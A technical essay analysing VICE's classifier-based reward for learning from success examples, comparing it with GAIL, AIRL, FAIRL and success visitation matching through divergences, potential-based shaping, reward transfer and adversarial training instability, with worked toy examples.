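GAIL and VICE use different formulas to turn their classifiers into rewards. Ghasemipour and colleagues showed that the choice of formula determines which divergence the policy minimises. Their framework covers the f-divergences, which include both directions of the KL divergence and the Jensen-Shannon divergence. The 2024 overview *Reinforcement Learning* takes the same approach, deriving GAIL and AIRL from a single formula by varying the divergence.

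For VICE's log-odds reward the argument takes two lines. With the best classifier on states, the log-odds equal $\log(p/\rho)$, so the average reward per step is

$$E_\rho\Big[\log\frac{p(s)}{\rho(s)}\Big]=-D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p).$$

Maximising it minimises the KL divergence from the policy's states to the examples, usually known as the reverse KL.

The reward depends on $\rho$ through the classifier, but a policy update keeps the classifier fixed, so an update need not improve the average reward even if that average is the right quantity. A small update does improve it for the log-odds reward, whose average is $-D_{KL}(\rho\|p)$. If the policy shifts a little time from state $x$ to state $y$, the average of the fixed reward rises in proportion to $r(y)-r(x)$. The derivative of $\rho\log(\rho/p)$ with respect to $\rho$ is $1-r$, so $D_{KL}(\rho\|p)$ falls in the same proportion.

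The same check works for the other rewards. For each one, the table gives the divergence that a small update reduces and the reward for an agent that walks straight along the line to state 4 and stays there ($\rho=0.8$ in state 4).

| Reward | State 4 | States 0 to 3 | Divergence that an update reduces |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\log D$ | −0.59 | $-\infty$ | $2D_{KL}(m\,\|\,p)$ |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.81 | 0 | $2D_{JS}(p,\rho)$ |
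| $\log D-\log(1-D)$ | 0.22 | $-\infty$ | $D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)$ |
| $D/(1-D)$ | 1.25 | 0 | $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho)$ |

The log-odds reward is the sum of the two rewards above it, and its divergence is also the sum of theirs:

$$D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)=2D_{JS}(p,\rho)+2D_{KL}(m\,\|\,p).$$

So VICE's reward is GAIL's plus a term that penalizes time spent in states with no examples. Ghasemipour and colleagues describe GAIL with the reward $\log D$, while Torabi and colleagues use $-\log(1-D)$. Only the second matches the Jensen-Shannon divergence exactly in this sense, although both are consistent with how people train generative adversarial networks.

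The catch matters for the forward KL, $D_{KL}(p\|\rho)$. Ghasemipour and colleagues reject the reward $D/(1-D)$ because its average under the policy is always 1, which they take to mean that the policy gets no signal. But with the classifier fixed, this reward is highest in state 4, so an update would move the agent toward the goal. Their method, FAIRL, instead uses the reward $-\frac{p}{\rho}\log\frac{p}{\rho}$, whose average under the policy is $-D_{KL}(p\|\rho)$. For the agent on the line, this reward is −0.28 in state 4 and 0 in states 0 to 3, so an update with a fixed classifier would drive the agent away from the goal.

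FAIRL still did about as well as AIRL in imitation experiments. This is plausibly because its reward rises with the log-odds when they are below −1, which is typical of states that look clearly unlike a demonstration. In the usual imitation benchmark, the reward may therefore increase as states look more like demonstrations for much of training. FAIRL would be risky with success examples, because at the goal the examples are much denser than the policy's visits.

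The direction of the KL divergence affects what an agent learns to imitate when the examples fall into separate groups. Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, argue that imitating any one group is often enough, and that GAIL and behavioural cloning often produce a mixture that matches none of them. They recommend the reverse KL, which VICE's reward minimises. If half the examples show one kind of success and half another, an agent that always produces the first kind has a reverse KL of $\log 2\approx0.69$ and an infinite forward KL.

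The reverse KL allows an agent to leave out a group, but an agent that divides its time equally between the two groups still scores better, because its divergence is 0. Ghasemipour and colleagues couldn't determine whether using the reverse KL helps in practice, because their demonstrations did not contain distinct kinds of behaviour.

### A target that no policy can match

With demonstrations, the minimum of each of these divergences is 0, and at that minimum the best discriminator outputs 1/2 everywhere. Fu, Luo and Levine give this as the reason GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward after training.

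VICE normally cannot reach that point, because its negatives include the states the policy visits on the way to the goal. The table compares the best possible policy on the line, which spends 80% of its time in state 4, with an early policy that spends 1% of its time there.

| | 1% of time at the goal | 80% of time at the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Best classifier output in state 4 | 0.990 | 0.556 |
| Log-odds reward in state 4 | 4.6 | 0.22 |
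| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.665 | 0.075 |
| Forward KL, $D_{KL}(p\,\|\,\rho)$ | 4.6 | 0.22 |
| Reverse KL, $D_{KL}(\rho\,\|\,p)$ | infinite | infinite |

The Jensen-Shannon divergence falls from near its maximum to 0.075, the lowest value it can reach, and the forward KL also falls. Both depend only on the time spent in state 4, so minimising either one gives the policy that reaches the goal fastest and stays there.

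The reverse KL is infinite for every policy, including these two, because state 0 never appears among the examples. Taken literally, VICE's divergence therefore can't be used to tell the best policy from the worst.

In practice the log-odds stay finite, because a network trained for a limited time on limited data does not output exactly 0. Some implementations also clip them. Ghasemipour and colleagues, for example, use a range of −10 to 10. With this clipping, the reward on the line is −10 for each step spent outside state 4. The reward at the goal is higher than at any other state by 14.6 per step for the early policy and 10.2 for the best policy. The agent always gains by reaching the goal sooner, so the clipped reward ranks the policies correctly.

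At the end of training, the incentive comes almost entirely from the penalty in the other states. The reward in state 4 contributes only 0.22 to the difference of 10.2. The clipping limit sets the size of the penalty; in an unclipped system, the network's design and amount of training set it instead. In episodes of 1,000 steps, the best policy spends 99.6% of its time at the goal, so the classifier's output there falls to 0.501 and the reward to 0.004, while the other states keep their penalty.

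The following table puts VICE beside the two imitation methods.

| | GAIL | GAIfO | VICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | States and actions from whole demonstrations | Consecutive states from whole demonstrations | States in which the task is finished |
| Discriminator's input | State and action | Two consecutive states | State and action, with the policy's action probability built in |
| Reward | $-\log(1-D)$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D-\log(1-D)$ |
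| Can a policy match the examples? | Yes | Yes | Usually not |
| Best discriminator after ideal training | 1/2 everywhere | 1/2 everywhere | Just over 1/2 at the goal, near 0 on the way there |

*Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), lists adversarial methods such as AIRL under learning from demonstrations. It treats learning from goals separately, with a reward that is either a success indicator or a distance to the goal state. VICE uses the training procedure of the adversarial methods, but its data is much like that used in learning from goals.

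Ghasemipour and colleagues come closest to VICE's situation in experiments where they wrote short programs to generate a desired distribution of states, then trained policies to match it by minimizing the reverse KL divergence. They point out that the target doesn't have to be a distribution that any policy can produce exactly. A moving point learned to trace a spiral and a figure eight, and a simulated arm learned to trace a wave on an imaginary cylinder.

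They also tried the task in which an arm pushes a cylinder to a target. For each imaginary episode, their program placed 50 points on a line from the arm to the cylinder and 50 more around the target position. Including the approach makes the target distribution closer to something an agent could do than VICE's success examples are. They report that the result was far from what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's usual reward. The experiment shows that matching an unattainable target distribution can produce sensible behaviour, but not how reliably, because they give only pictures of the resulting distributions.

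### Matching examples or maximising success

There is a good reason to match distributions when learning from demonstrations. *Visual Adversarial Imitation Learning using Variational Models* (2021) explains that a small divergence from the demonstrator limits how much worse the policy can be under the demonstrator's reward, even though that reward is unknown. The argument uses the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, the average reward per step under the two distributions differs by at most this distance.

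A version of this guarantee also holds for success examples. If every example is a true success, failures have probability 0 among the examples, so the share of time a policy spends in failure can't exceed its total variation distance from the examples. For the best policy on the line, the share and the distance are both 0.2.

A policy close to the examples must succeed most of the time, but a policy can succeed most of the time and still be far from the examples. Suppose the photographs show states 4 and 9 equally often, and the user would be content with either. An agent that walks to state 4 and stays there spends 80% of its 20 steps in a success state. An agent that continues to state 9 spends only 60% of its steps in success states, with one step in state 4 and 11 in state 9. A user who cares only about success would therefore choose the first agent, even though it never reaches state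 9.

Matching the examples favors a different policy. If the agent always stops at state 4, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.26. If it walks on to state 9 in half of its episodes, the divergence falls to 0.12, but its time in success also falls, to 70%. The divergence is lowest very close to this even split. So an agent trained with GAIL's reward would spend 10 percentage points less of its time in success to resemble the photographs more closely.

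VICE's log-odds reward does this much less, because it heavily penalises the extra steps between states 4 and 9. Ignoring the entropy bonus, the two plans earn the same total reward when the agent walks on to state 9 in about 4% of episodes if the log-odds are clipped at −10, or about 21% if they are clipped at −5. The harsher the penalty on states without examples, the closer VICE comes to maximising the time spent in states that resemble some example. Matching the proportions of the examples then matters only among plans that spend about the same amount of time in those states. This is an advantage of the log-odds reward that the reverse KL does not show, because it is infinite.

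Longer episodes also reduce the conflict. In 1,000 steps, walking on to state 9 takes the agent out of success for only four of about 996 steps, so it can match the photographs and still spend nearly all of that time in success. However, it may never find the second kind of success. Ghasemipour and colleagues warn that a policy may struggle greatly to find and cover separate regions of a target distribution. They say demonstrations avoid this problem because their distribution comes from a policy that already covers those regions. Even when the agent finds both kinds of success, alternating updates can make it swing between them.

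A harsh penalty does not help when the examples leave out some kinds of success. If the user photographs only state 9 but would also have accepted state 4, the best classifier outputs 0 in state 4 and the agent walks past it. The agent then spends 60% of its time in success instead of 80%, and a stronger penalty only increases its incentive to move on. A network may generalise from state 9 to state 4 if the two look alike, but continued training on negatives from state 4 counteracts this.

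Mistakes in the examples have the opposite effect. If 5% of the photographs show the mug beside the coaster, an agent that matches them perfectly leaves the mug there 5% of the time, whereas one that maximised success would always put it on the coaster.

The last difference is between the chance of success and the time spent at the goal. A visitation distribution pools time steps from all episodes, so it doesn't record how many episodes succeeded. Suppose a slow method always works and leaves the agent at the goal for 8 of its 20 steps, or 40% of the time. A fast method works in only 60% of episodes but then leaves the agent at the goal for 16 steps, so over all episodes the agent spends 48% of its time there. The fast method gives the classifier more goal states, every finite divergence is smaller, and the clipped reward is higher. But someone who wants a mug on a coaster would usually prefer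 the slow method, because it never fails.

A sparse success reward given at every step leads to the same choice, with an average total of 9.6 against 8, so this choice isn't specific to imitation. The ANY query would favour the slow method, but it needs event probabilities, and VICE's log-odds are not probabilities.

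## What kind of reward the classifier supplies

In the Ant and Pusher tasks, VICE came closer to the goal than an agent rewarded for true success. Fu and colleagues attribute this to an "automated shaping effect". Shaping means rewarding progress so the agent can learn before it first reaches the goal. However, the agent may learn to collect the rewards for progress instead of finishing the task. A theorem from 1999 describes which added rewards avoid this risk, and VICE's reward is generally not one of them.

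### Rewards for progress that don't change the task

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, asked which changes to a reward leave the optimal policy the same. Their answer is potential-based shaping. Choose any function $\Phi(s)$ of the state, called a potential, and for every move from $s$ to $s'$ add

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The added rewards largely cancel along a trajectory. Without discounting, they sum to the potential of the last state minus that of the first, whatever route the agent takes. In an endless task with discounting, the last term shrinks to zero and every policy from a given starting state gains the same amount, $-\Phi(s_1)$, so the ranking of policies stays the same. In an episode of fixed length, the last state's potential remains, and the ranking is guaranteed to stay the same only if that potential is zero.

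Suppose an agent on the line of ten states earns the sparse success reward of 1 per step in state 4, plus a bonus of 3 for each move towards state 4. Once at the goal, it earns 2 by staying for two more steps, but 1 + 3 = 4 by stepping to state 3 and back, so it will learn to shuttle between the two states. With the potential $\Phi(s)=-3|s-4|$ and no discounting, the agent still gains 3 for each move towards the goal but loses 3 for each move away, so shuttling earns only 1, less than the 2 for staying. Ng and colleagues attribute some well-known shaping bugs to rewards that are not potential-based, and they give methods for building potentials from distances and subgoals.

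*Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* also proves a converse result that, unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential-based shaping or multiplication by a positive number may make the optimal policy worse. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of transformations that preserve a task's optimal policies. A reward change that isn't potential-based can still produce the right behaviour in a particular environment, but one has to check this for that environment.

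VICE's learned reward would be a potential-based version of the sparse success reward if it equalled that reward plus a potential term, up to scale and a constant. This comparison is possible even though VICE has no true reward to which it could add such a term. On the line, a learned reward that depends only on the state and rises on the way to the goal never meets this condition. From state 3, for example, the agent can move to state 2, 3 or 4. The difference between the two rewards in state 3 is the same for all three moves, so the potential $\Phi$ must have the same value in all three next states. Applying this argument along the line shows that $\Phi$ is constant everywhere, and a constant potential gives no guidance, so it can't account for the rise in the learned reward.

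Fu and colleagues report learning curves and final distances as evidence for shaping. These results show that the learned reward made the search easier, but not that it preserved the optimal policy.

### Where the guidance comes from

A perfect classifier would give the agent almost no guidance. With all success examples in state 4, the best output is 0 in each of states 0 to 3, so a step from state 0 to state 1 doesn't increase the reward. The guidance comes from the imperfections of a network trained for a limited time, whose output changes gradually between similar inputs. A mug 5 centimetres from the coaster therefore usually gets a higher score than one 20 centimetres away. Later versions of VICE encourage these gradual changes with mixup, which trains the classifier on blends of images.

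The logarithm then makes small differences in the classifier's output matter. Suppose the score rises by 2 with each state and reaches 0.22 at the goal. The best classifier would give the goal that score if the agent walked straight to state 4 and stayed. The table gives the classifier's output and three rewards computed from it.

| State | Output $D$ | $-\log(1-D)$ | $\log D$ | Log-odds reward |
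|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | −7.78 | −7.78 |
| 1 | 0.003 | 0.003 | −5.78 | −5.78 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0.023 | −3.80 | −3.78 |
| 3 | 0.144 | 0.156 | −1.94 | −1.78 |
| 4 | 0.555 | 0.809 | −0.59 | 0.22 |

If the reward were $D$ itself, moving from state 0 to state 1 would raise the agent's reward by only 0.003 per step. With the log-odds, it raises the reward by 2, as much as the last move does. GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is nearly flat far from the goal, while $\log D$ flattens as the output approaches 1. The log-odds flatten in neither region, so they are good at guiding the agent over long distances. They also magnify the classifier's errors, because the difference between outputs of 0.0004 and 0.003 may be an accident of training.

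The negatives also guide the agent, because the optimal classifier's log-odds, $\log p(s)-\log\rho(s)$, are higher for states that the policy rarely visits, for a given $p(s)$. The average of $-\log\rho(s)$ over the policy's own visits is the entropy of the visitation distribution, so the reward encourages the agent to spread out over states that look somewhat like success, which helps exploration. This guidance changes in every round and fades in any state where the agent settles. In general, none of the three effects is potential-based.

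### Stopping at a near miss

Suppose the reward is the output of a fixed classifier, which is 0.9 for a mug on its coaster, 0.6 for a mug leaning against the coaster's edge, and 0 for everything else. The arm needs 2 steps to get the mug to the edge and 10 to put it on the coaster. An episode has 20 steps.

| Plan | Sparse success reward | Classifier's output as reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at the edge | 0 | 18 × 0.6 = 10.8 |
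| Go on to the coaster | 10 | 10 × 0.9 = 9.0 |

The classifier ranks the two positions correctly, but the agent that maximises its output leaves the mug at the edge, because the early reward there outweighs the higher reward that comes later on the coaster. In episodes longer than 26 steps, the coaster earns more in total, so whether the same classifier leads to the right behaviour depends on episode length.

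Using the log-odds as the reward doesn't remove the trap. If the classifier outputs 0.1 along the way instead of 0, the log-odds total 2.9 for stopping at the edge and 0 for going on to the coaster. Going on earns more only if the episode lasts at least 22 steps. A potential-based reward from the same classifier does avoid the trap. The agent then earns the change in output at each step, which totals 0.6 for stopping at the edge and 0.9 for going on.

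VICE removes the trap by retraining the classifier. An agent that stops at the edge spends 18 of its 20 steps there, and VICE uses those states as negatives. No success example shows a mug at the edge, so an optimal classifier would output 0 there. The coaster becomes the better place to stop once the output at the edge falls below 0.5, so the output doesn't have to reach 0.

After the agent switches to the coaster, it spends half its time in success states. If every success example shows the mug on the coaster, the classifier's optimal output there is now $1/(1+0.5)\approx0.67$, and the plan earns 6.7 in total. The output at the edge must now stay below 0.37 for the coaster to remain the better choice. But the latest policy no longer spends time at the edge, so if the negatives come only from that policy, none of them lower the output there. Because the two positions look alike, the network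 may drift back towards its earlier output for the edge.

Fu, Luo and Levine describe this problem in AIRL, where the reward can "forget" the signal it gave to an earlier policy. They reduce it by including samples from the previous 20 rounds among the negatives. In the example, this keeps the edge's output low for some time after the agent leaves.

Even with older negatives, retraining only removes traps that the agent has visited. Because the network generalises between similar images, lowering the score at the edge may also lower the score on the coaster. The agent also still has to find its way to the coaster, now with less reward from the classifier for getting close.

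### Rewards that still work when the environment changes

Fu, Luo and Levine also warn that a reward taken from the end of training is hard to optimise from scratch, because it is fitted to the latest policy's samples. This is a problem for anyone who wants to keep the reward and train a new policy on it, perhaps for a robot with different legs. AIRL's main theorem concerns this kind of reuse, which potential-based shaping can prevent.

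When AIRL succeeds in imitating a demonstrator, its score $f$ equals the demonstrator's advantage function, the value of an action minus the value of the state. If each action has one certain outcome, this is

$$f(s,a)=r(s)+\gamma V(s')-V(s).$$

The classifier supplies the true reward plus a shaping term whose potential is the value function $V$. This reward has the correct optimal policy in the original environment, but it may not in another, because a score that depends only on $s$ and $a$ already incorporates the next state from the original environment.

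Fu, Luo and Levine give an example with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent returns to S from either one. The true reward is 1 for returning from A and −1 for returning from B. Shaping this reward with a potential of 1 in A, −1 in B and 0 in S moves it one step earlier, to the choice of a or b. The best policy is still to choose a. If the two actions are then swapped, so that a leads to B, an agent with the shaped reward still chooses a. It receives a shaped reward of 1 each time, but its true reward is −1 on every round trip.

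They call a learned reward "disentangled" if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under every set of transition probabilities in question. Their theorem says that a learned reward is disentangled for all transition probabilities if three conditions hold:

- The true reward depends only on the state, and so does the learned one.
- The learned reward makes the same policy optimal as the true reward does in the training environment.
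- The training environment satisfies a "decomposability" condition. Two states are linked if the agent can reach both in one step from some third state, or if a chain of such links connects them. Every state must be linked to every other.

The proof uses the argument from the line of ten states. Two state-only rewards with the same optimal policy can differ only by a potential term. The potential must be equal in all states reachable from the same state, and the links between states make it constant everywhere, so the learned reward equals the true one plus a constant. Fu, Luo and Levine also prove a converse, that a reward disentangled for all transition probabilities cannot depend on the action or the next state.

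The line meets the decomposability condition. A ring of ten states on which the agent must move at every step does not, because every move is between an even-numbered state and an odd-numbered one. A learned reward can then add 1 in every odd state and subtract 1 in every even one. Without discounting, these extra rewards cancel because the agent always alternates between odd and even states. If it later becomes able to stand still, it can stay in an odd state and collect the extra 1 at every step.

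To put the theorem into practice, they split the score into a reward and a separate network for the shaping:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

If transitions are deterministic and training finds the best possible $f$, then $g$ is the true reward plus a constant and $h$ is the optimal value function plus a constant.

They tested this by learning a reward in one environment and training a new policy on it in another. In random environments with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward up to a constant, and a policy trained on that reward under different transitions was optimal. A version whose reward also depended on the action did only slightly better than acting at random.

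In a maze task, a point had to go round a wall on the left during training and on the right during the test. Only the state-only version of AIRL reached the goal consistently. The other methods learned to repeat a path that the wall blocked in the test. In the last test, a simulated ant learned to run on four legs, and then two of its front legs were shrunk and disabled. Over five runs, a policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward scored 130 on average, compared with 316 for one trained on the true reward and −59 for one copied directly from GAIL. With AIRL's reward, the ant turned to face forwards and crawled on its hind legs, a gait absent from the demonstrations. The learned reward thus specified the ant's goal, though it was a much weaker training signal than the true reward.

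Restricting the reward to states lowers performance when the environment stays the same. On the standard imitation benchmarks, the state-only version scored 892 on HalfCheetah and 1,089 on Ant, while the unrestricted version scored 1,840 and 1,239.

### Why success examples don't inherit the theorem

VICE's score depends only on the state when the examples are photographs, but it fails the second condition. The policy usually can't match success examples the way it can match demonstrations, so the score doesn't converge to an advantage function.

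On the line, the ideal result is harmless in states 0 to 4, where the clipped log-odds are a rescaled version of the sparse reward. But the reward is arbitrary in states 5 to 9, which appear in neither training set. If a new environment starts the agent in state 9, it has to cross five states for which the classifier had no training data. In theory, maximum-entropy demonstrations should cover more states, because the demonstrator takes every action with nonzero probability.

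A state-only score can also contain information about the training environment through $\rho(s)$. Suppose the photographs show two kinds of success equally often, but the policy reaches one of them a tenth as often as the other because a wall is in the way. The score of the less-visited state is then higher by $\log 10\approx2.3$, and this difference remains in the reward after someone removes the wall.

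Users of VICE can often avoid the problem by training a new classifier along with the new policy. They can reuse the same photographs, which still show what success looks like after the environment changes.

Results on whether AIRL's rewards transfer have been mixed. Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite several groups that found poor transfer and blamed the decomposability condition or gaps in the proof. They propose a different condition, that $P-I$ has rank one less than the number of states, where $P$ is the matrix of state-to-state probabilities under the optimal policy and $I$ is the identity matrix. They show that a large, randomly drawn $P$ satisfies this condition with high probability, and they conclude that the theory is sound and that noisy policy training causes the failures.

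This condition looks too weak. On the ring with forced moves, an optimal policy that keeps returning to one goal gives $P-I$ the required rank of nine, but the alternating bonus still changes the reward without changing the optimal policy. The random matrices are also a lenient test because nearly every state in them can lead to every other, which also satisfies the original condition, whereas a robot arm can reach only nearby positions in one step. Zhang and colleagues extend the analysis to cases with some prior knowledge, such as the location of obstacles.

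Their practical advice, which doesn't depend on the rank condition, is to learn the reward with an algorithm that trains only on the current policy's data and then train the new policy off-policy. The first choice makes training steadier, and the second uses each sample more than once. They report significantly better transfer from this combination.

### When episodes can end early

AIRL's theorem determines the reward only up to an additive constant. This constant matters when the agent can end an episode, because a positive value encourages the agent to continue and a negative value encourages it to stop.

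The same issue affects every reward made from a classifier. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out that the rewards in adversarial imitation have an implicit bias, which suits some environments and leads to poor behaviour in others. They trace this bias to how standard programs handle absorbing states, the states in which an agent remains once an episode is over. If a program stops there, the agent in effect earns 0 for every remaining step, which is good if the other rewards are negative and bad if they are positive.

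GAIL's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is never negative, so it favours long episodes. Suppose an episode ends when the agent reaches state 4, with the outputs in the table above. An agent that walks to state 3 arrives at step 4. From there to the end, it earns 0.16 + 0.81 = 0.97 if it enters state 4 next, but 17 × 0.156 = 2.65 if it waits in state 3 until step 20, so it learns to stay next to the goal.

The reward $\log D$ is never positive, so it favours short episodes. This helps if only success ends an episode, but not if failure can end one too. For example, if the agent can immediately fall off the left end of the line, ending the episode after one step in state 0, falling earns −7.78, while walking to the goal earns −19.9. The log-odds can be positive or negative, but they also favour falling here. With them, walking to the goal earns −18.9 if the episode ends there, and −15.6 if the agent can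 stay until step 20.

A program can remove the bias by continuing to give rewards after an episode ends. If the agent that reaches state 4 earns 0.81 for each remaining step, as though it had stayed there, entering the goal earns 13.1 and waiting in state 3 still earns 2.65. After a fall, the remaining steps should earn the low reward of a failed state. VICE's derivation assumes episodes of fixed length, so stopping episodes early requires this correction.

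### Adding the classifier's reward to a true one

A learned reward is safer beside a true success reward than in its place. Tsao and colleagues make this combination in success visitation matching. It requires a true outcome reward $r^{\text{out}}$, which is 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and it sorts past episodes into successes and failures. For step $t$, let $w^+_t(s,a)$ be the share of successful episodes in which the agent was in state $s$ and took action $a$, and let $w^-_t(s,a)$ be the same share for failed episodes. The reward is

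$$r_t(s,a)=r^{\text{out}}(s)+\lambda\,\text{clip}_\beta\Big(\log\frac{w^+_t(s,a)}{w^-_t(s,a)}\Big),$$

where $\text{clip}_\beta$ limits the logarithm to the range from $-\beta$ to $\beta$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A discriminator estimates the ratio. After every episode the algorithm adds the new data to the matching set and updates both the discriminator and the policy.

The positives here include every step of a successful episode, so the agent earns reward for approaching a bowl as well as for having placed it on a plate. They also include the agent's own later successes, which VICE would label as negatives.

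Tsao and colleagues prove that if transitions are deterministic and the shares come from counting, any policy that maximises the combined reward also maximises the true one, even though the added term is not potential-based. This holds for any set of past episodes and any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$.

The proof works back from the end of the episode. Suppose an action makes success impossible in the time left. With deterministic transitions, no successful episode can have included that action at that step, so $w^+_t=0$ and the agent earns the minimum, $-\lambda\beta$. The same is true of every later step. A plan that succeeds earns at least the minimum at each step and 1 more for the success, so it always earns more than a plan that takes that action.

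The argument fails when transitions are random. Suppose a task takes one action, and action $a$ succeeds 50% of the time and action $b$ 60%. The agent has tried $a$ once, successfully, and $b$ ten times, with six successes. No failed episode contains $a$, so its log ratio is infinite and clipping reduces it to $\beta$. With $\lambda=0.05$ and $\beta=20$, the settings used in one set of simulated experiments, $a$ has an expected reward of $0.5 + 0.05 \times 20 = 1.5$ and $b$ about 0.59. The agent will choose $a$ until some attempts fail. More data fixes this example, but the theorem still doesn't cover random transitions.

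The implementation also departs from the theorem in two ways. It replaces counts with a neural network, which may score a dead end highly if it resembles a promising state. It also uses one discriminator for all time steps, so an agent could earn reward for lingering in states on the way to success when too little time is left to succeed. Tsao and colleagues tested a discriminator that receives the time step and found no improvement on average, so this second risk seems small in their tasks.

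The main experiments fine-tune robot policies that have already learned from demonstrations. On 16 simulated kitchen tasks from the LIBERO benchmark, the starting policies succeeded in 1% to 55% of attempts. Success visitation matching raised the average success rate in each of three kitchen scenes above 80%, with either of two fine-tuning algorithms. With one of these algorithms, it either needed at most half as many samples as the alternatives or reached a clearly higher success rate. On three tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, it reached about 90% success, while the other methods brought no improvement. It also roughly halved the number of steps that $\pi_0$, a general robot model with 3.3 billion parameters, needed to reach 90% on four tasks.

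The tasks for a physical arm were to put a toy corn cob in a pot, open a drawer and cover a knife with a cloth. A person judged each outcome. The method's success rate exceeded 80% on all three tasks, and training took 60 to 90 minutes. With the outcome reward alone, the arm did not learn the first two tasks.

Tsao and colleagues do not include VICE among the baselines in their paper or its appendices, although they write that they will show their method significantly outperforms a group of earlier methods that includes it. The nearest baseline is a version of GAIL that keeps the first successful episodes as fixed positives, treats all later episodes as negatives and adds the true outcome reward. It did worse than success visitation matching in the LIBERO experiments, which suggests that updating the positives helps. VICE differs from this baseline in two important ways: it has no outcome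 reward, and its positives show only finished tasks.

Their ablations, which change one part of the method at a time, are more relevant to VICE. Several increasing functions of the discriminator's output improved on the outcome reward alone, and the log-odds were the most consistent. In a simulated task where an arm moves a can, learning slowed as they increased the number of successful episodes among the negatives. VICE also includes successful episodes among its negatives, by design, once its policy begins to succeed.

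In another experiment, however, GAIL did essentially as well as their method, even though it did not use the outcome reward. An agent learned two tasks from the Robomimic benchmark, including the can task, from scratch with 200 successful demonstrations. Both methods clearly beat the outcome reward alone. Tsao and colleagues suggest that the two discriminators trained on similar data, because a new agent fails at first and both methods treat those failed episodes as negatives. This also explains how GAIL could avoid the slowdown seen in the ablation, where successes were among the negatives from the start. For easy tasks, then, an adversarial reward can replace the true one if the agent has whole demonstrations to learn from, but the experiment did not test photographs of the end result.

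## Why training becomes unstable, and the remedies

VICE has neither the fixed data set of an ordinary classifier nor the fixed reward of an ordinary reinforcement learning agent. Each new policy changes the classifier's negative examples, and each new classifier changes the policy's reward, so training can break down even after the agent has found a good solution. When Singh and colleagues used VICE to teach a simulated arm to open a door, some runs succeeded and others failed with the same settings. Researchers have tested most of the remedies on imitation from full demonstrations, and only a few on learning from success examples.

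### Two players going round in a circle

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin, 2018) reduces adversarial training to an example with two parameters, $\theta$ and $w$. All the real examples are at 0 on a line, and the generator, which corresponds to VICE's policy, puts all its samples at $\theta$. The discriminator gives a point $x$ the score $wx$, where a higher score means more like the examples. (The paper uses the opposite sign, which makes no difference here.) Training should end at $\theta=0$ and $w=0$, where the samples match the examples and the discriminator gives every point the same score.

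If both players follow the gradient of the logistic objective in very small steps, they move according to

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=w\,\sigma(w\theta),\qquad \frac{dw}{dt}=-\theta\,\sigma(w\theta),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $\theta$ and the second by $w$ gives two terms that cancel when added, so $\theta^2+w^2$ stays constant and $(\theta,w)$ moves around a circle instead of converging to its centre. If the samples start at $\theta=1$, the discriminator makes its slope negative, which pushes them left towards 0. But the slope is steepest when they arrive, so they overshoot, and the discriminator has to reverse its slope to push them back.

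With steps of realistic size, the players still don't reach the centre. If both move at the same time with learning rate $h$, each step near the centre multiplies their distance from it by $\sqrt{1+h^2/4}$, which compounds to a 3.5-fold increase over 1,000 steps at $h=0.1$. If they take turns, as in VICE, they circle the centre at a roughly constant distance.

VICE's policy follows the log-odds, which changes the first equation to $d\theta/dt=w$. The circle then becomes a very slow inward spiral. With infinitely small steps, the distance to the center takes about 540 laps to shrink from 0.1 to 0.05. Mescheder and colleagues report similarly slow convergence for a generator loss from Goodfellow and colleagues' original GAN paper.

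Once the samples reach 0, every slope fits the data equally well, so nothing pulls $w$ back to 0. A gradient penalty provides this pull by subtracting $\frac c2$ times the average squared slope of the score from the discriminator's objective, which adds $-cw$ to the equation for $w$. With $c=0.2$, the distance from the centre falls by about 72% each cycle, and from $c=1$ upwards the circling stops. Adding random noise to both of the discriminator's data sets also makes the two players converge. A popular alternative penalty, which pulls the slope towards 1 instead of 0, never converges in this model, though it has worked well in practice.

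Mescheder and colleagues also prove that training with the penalty converges for larger networks under two main conditions. Training has to start close enough to the solution, and the generator has to be able to reproduce the examples exactly. Success examples usually violate the second condition. Their experiments were on image generation, where the penalty kept training on large sets of photographs stable. Without it, training soon collapsed to a few kinds of image. An image generator also learns differently from a reinforcement learning agent, because it follows the slope of the discriminator's score directly, while the agent receives only the scores of the states it visits.

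In *C-GAIL*, Luo, Pearce and colleagues (2024) analyse the imitation method GAIL using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system to a target and keeping it there. They show that GAIL can't converge to the desired equilibrium, and they add a term to its objective that pushes training towards it. Their stability proof covers only a simplified, one-step problem. In their experiments, the term sped up several existing versions of GAIL, reduced the oscillations and brought the policy closer to the expert's behaviour.

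### Ten equally good slots

Circling is easier to picture in a task with several solutions, such as placing a book on a shelf with ten equally good empty slots. The success examples cover the slots evenly, so each has $p=0.1$. The robot learns to use slot 1 and spends 80% of its time with the book there. The best classifier output for slot 1 is $0.1/(0.1+0.8)=0.111$, and the log-odds reward is −2.08. None of the negatives come from the other nine slots, so the output there approaches 1. The next policy update therefore moves the robot away from slot 1, even though it was a correct solution.

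If the negatives come only from the latest policy, slot 1 recovers its high score as soon as the robot stops going there, and the robot can cycle through the slots indefinitely. Reaching any of these slots counts as a success, but during each switch the robot unlearns one slot before it has learned the next. If training stops during a switch, the robot will have mastered neither slot.

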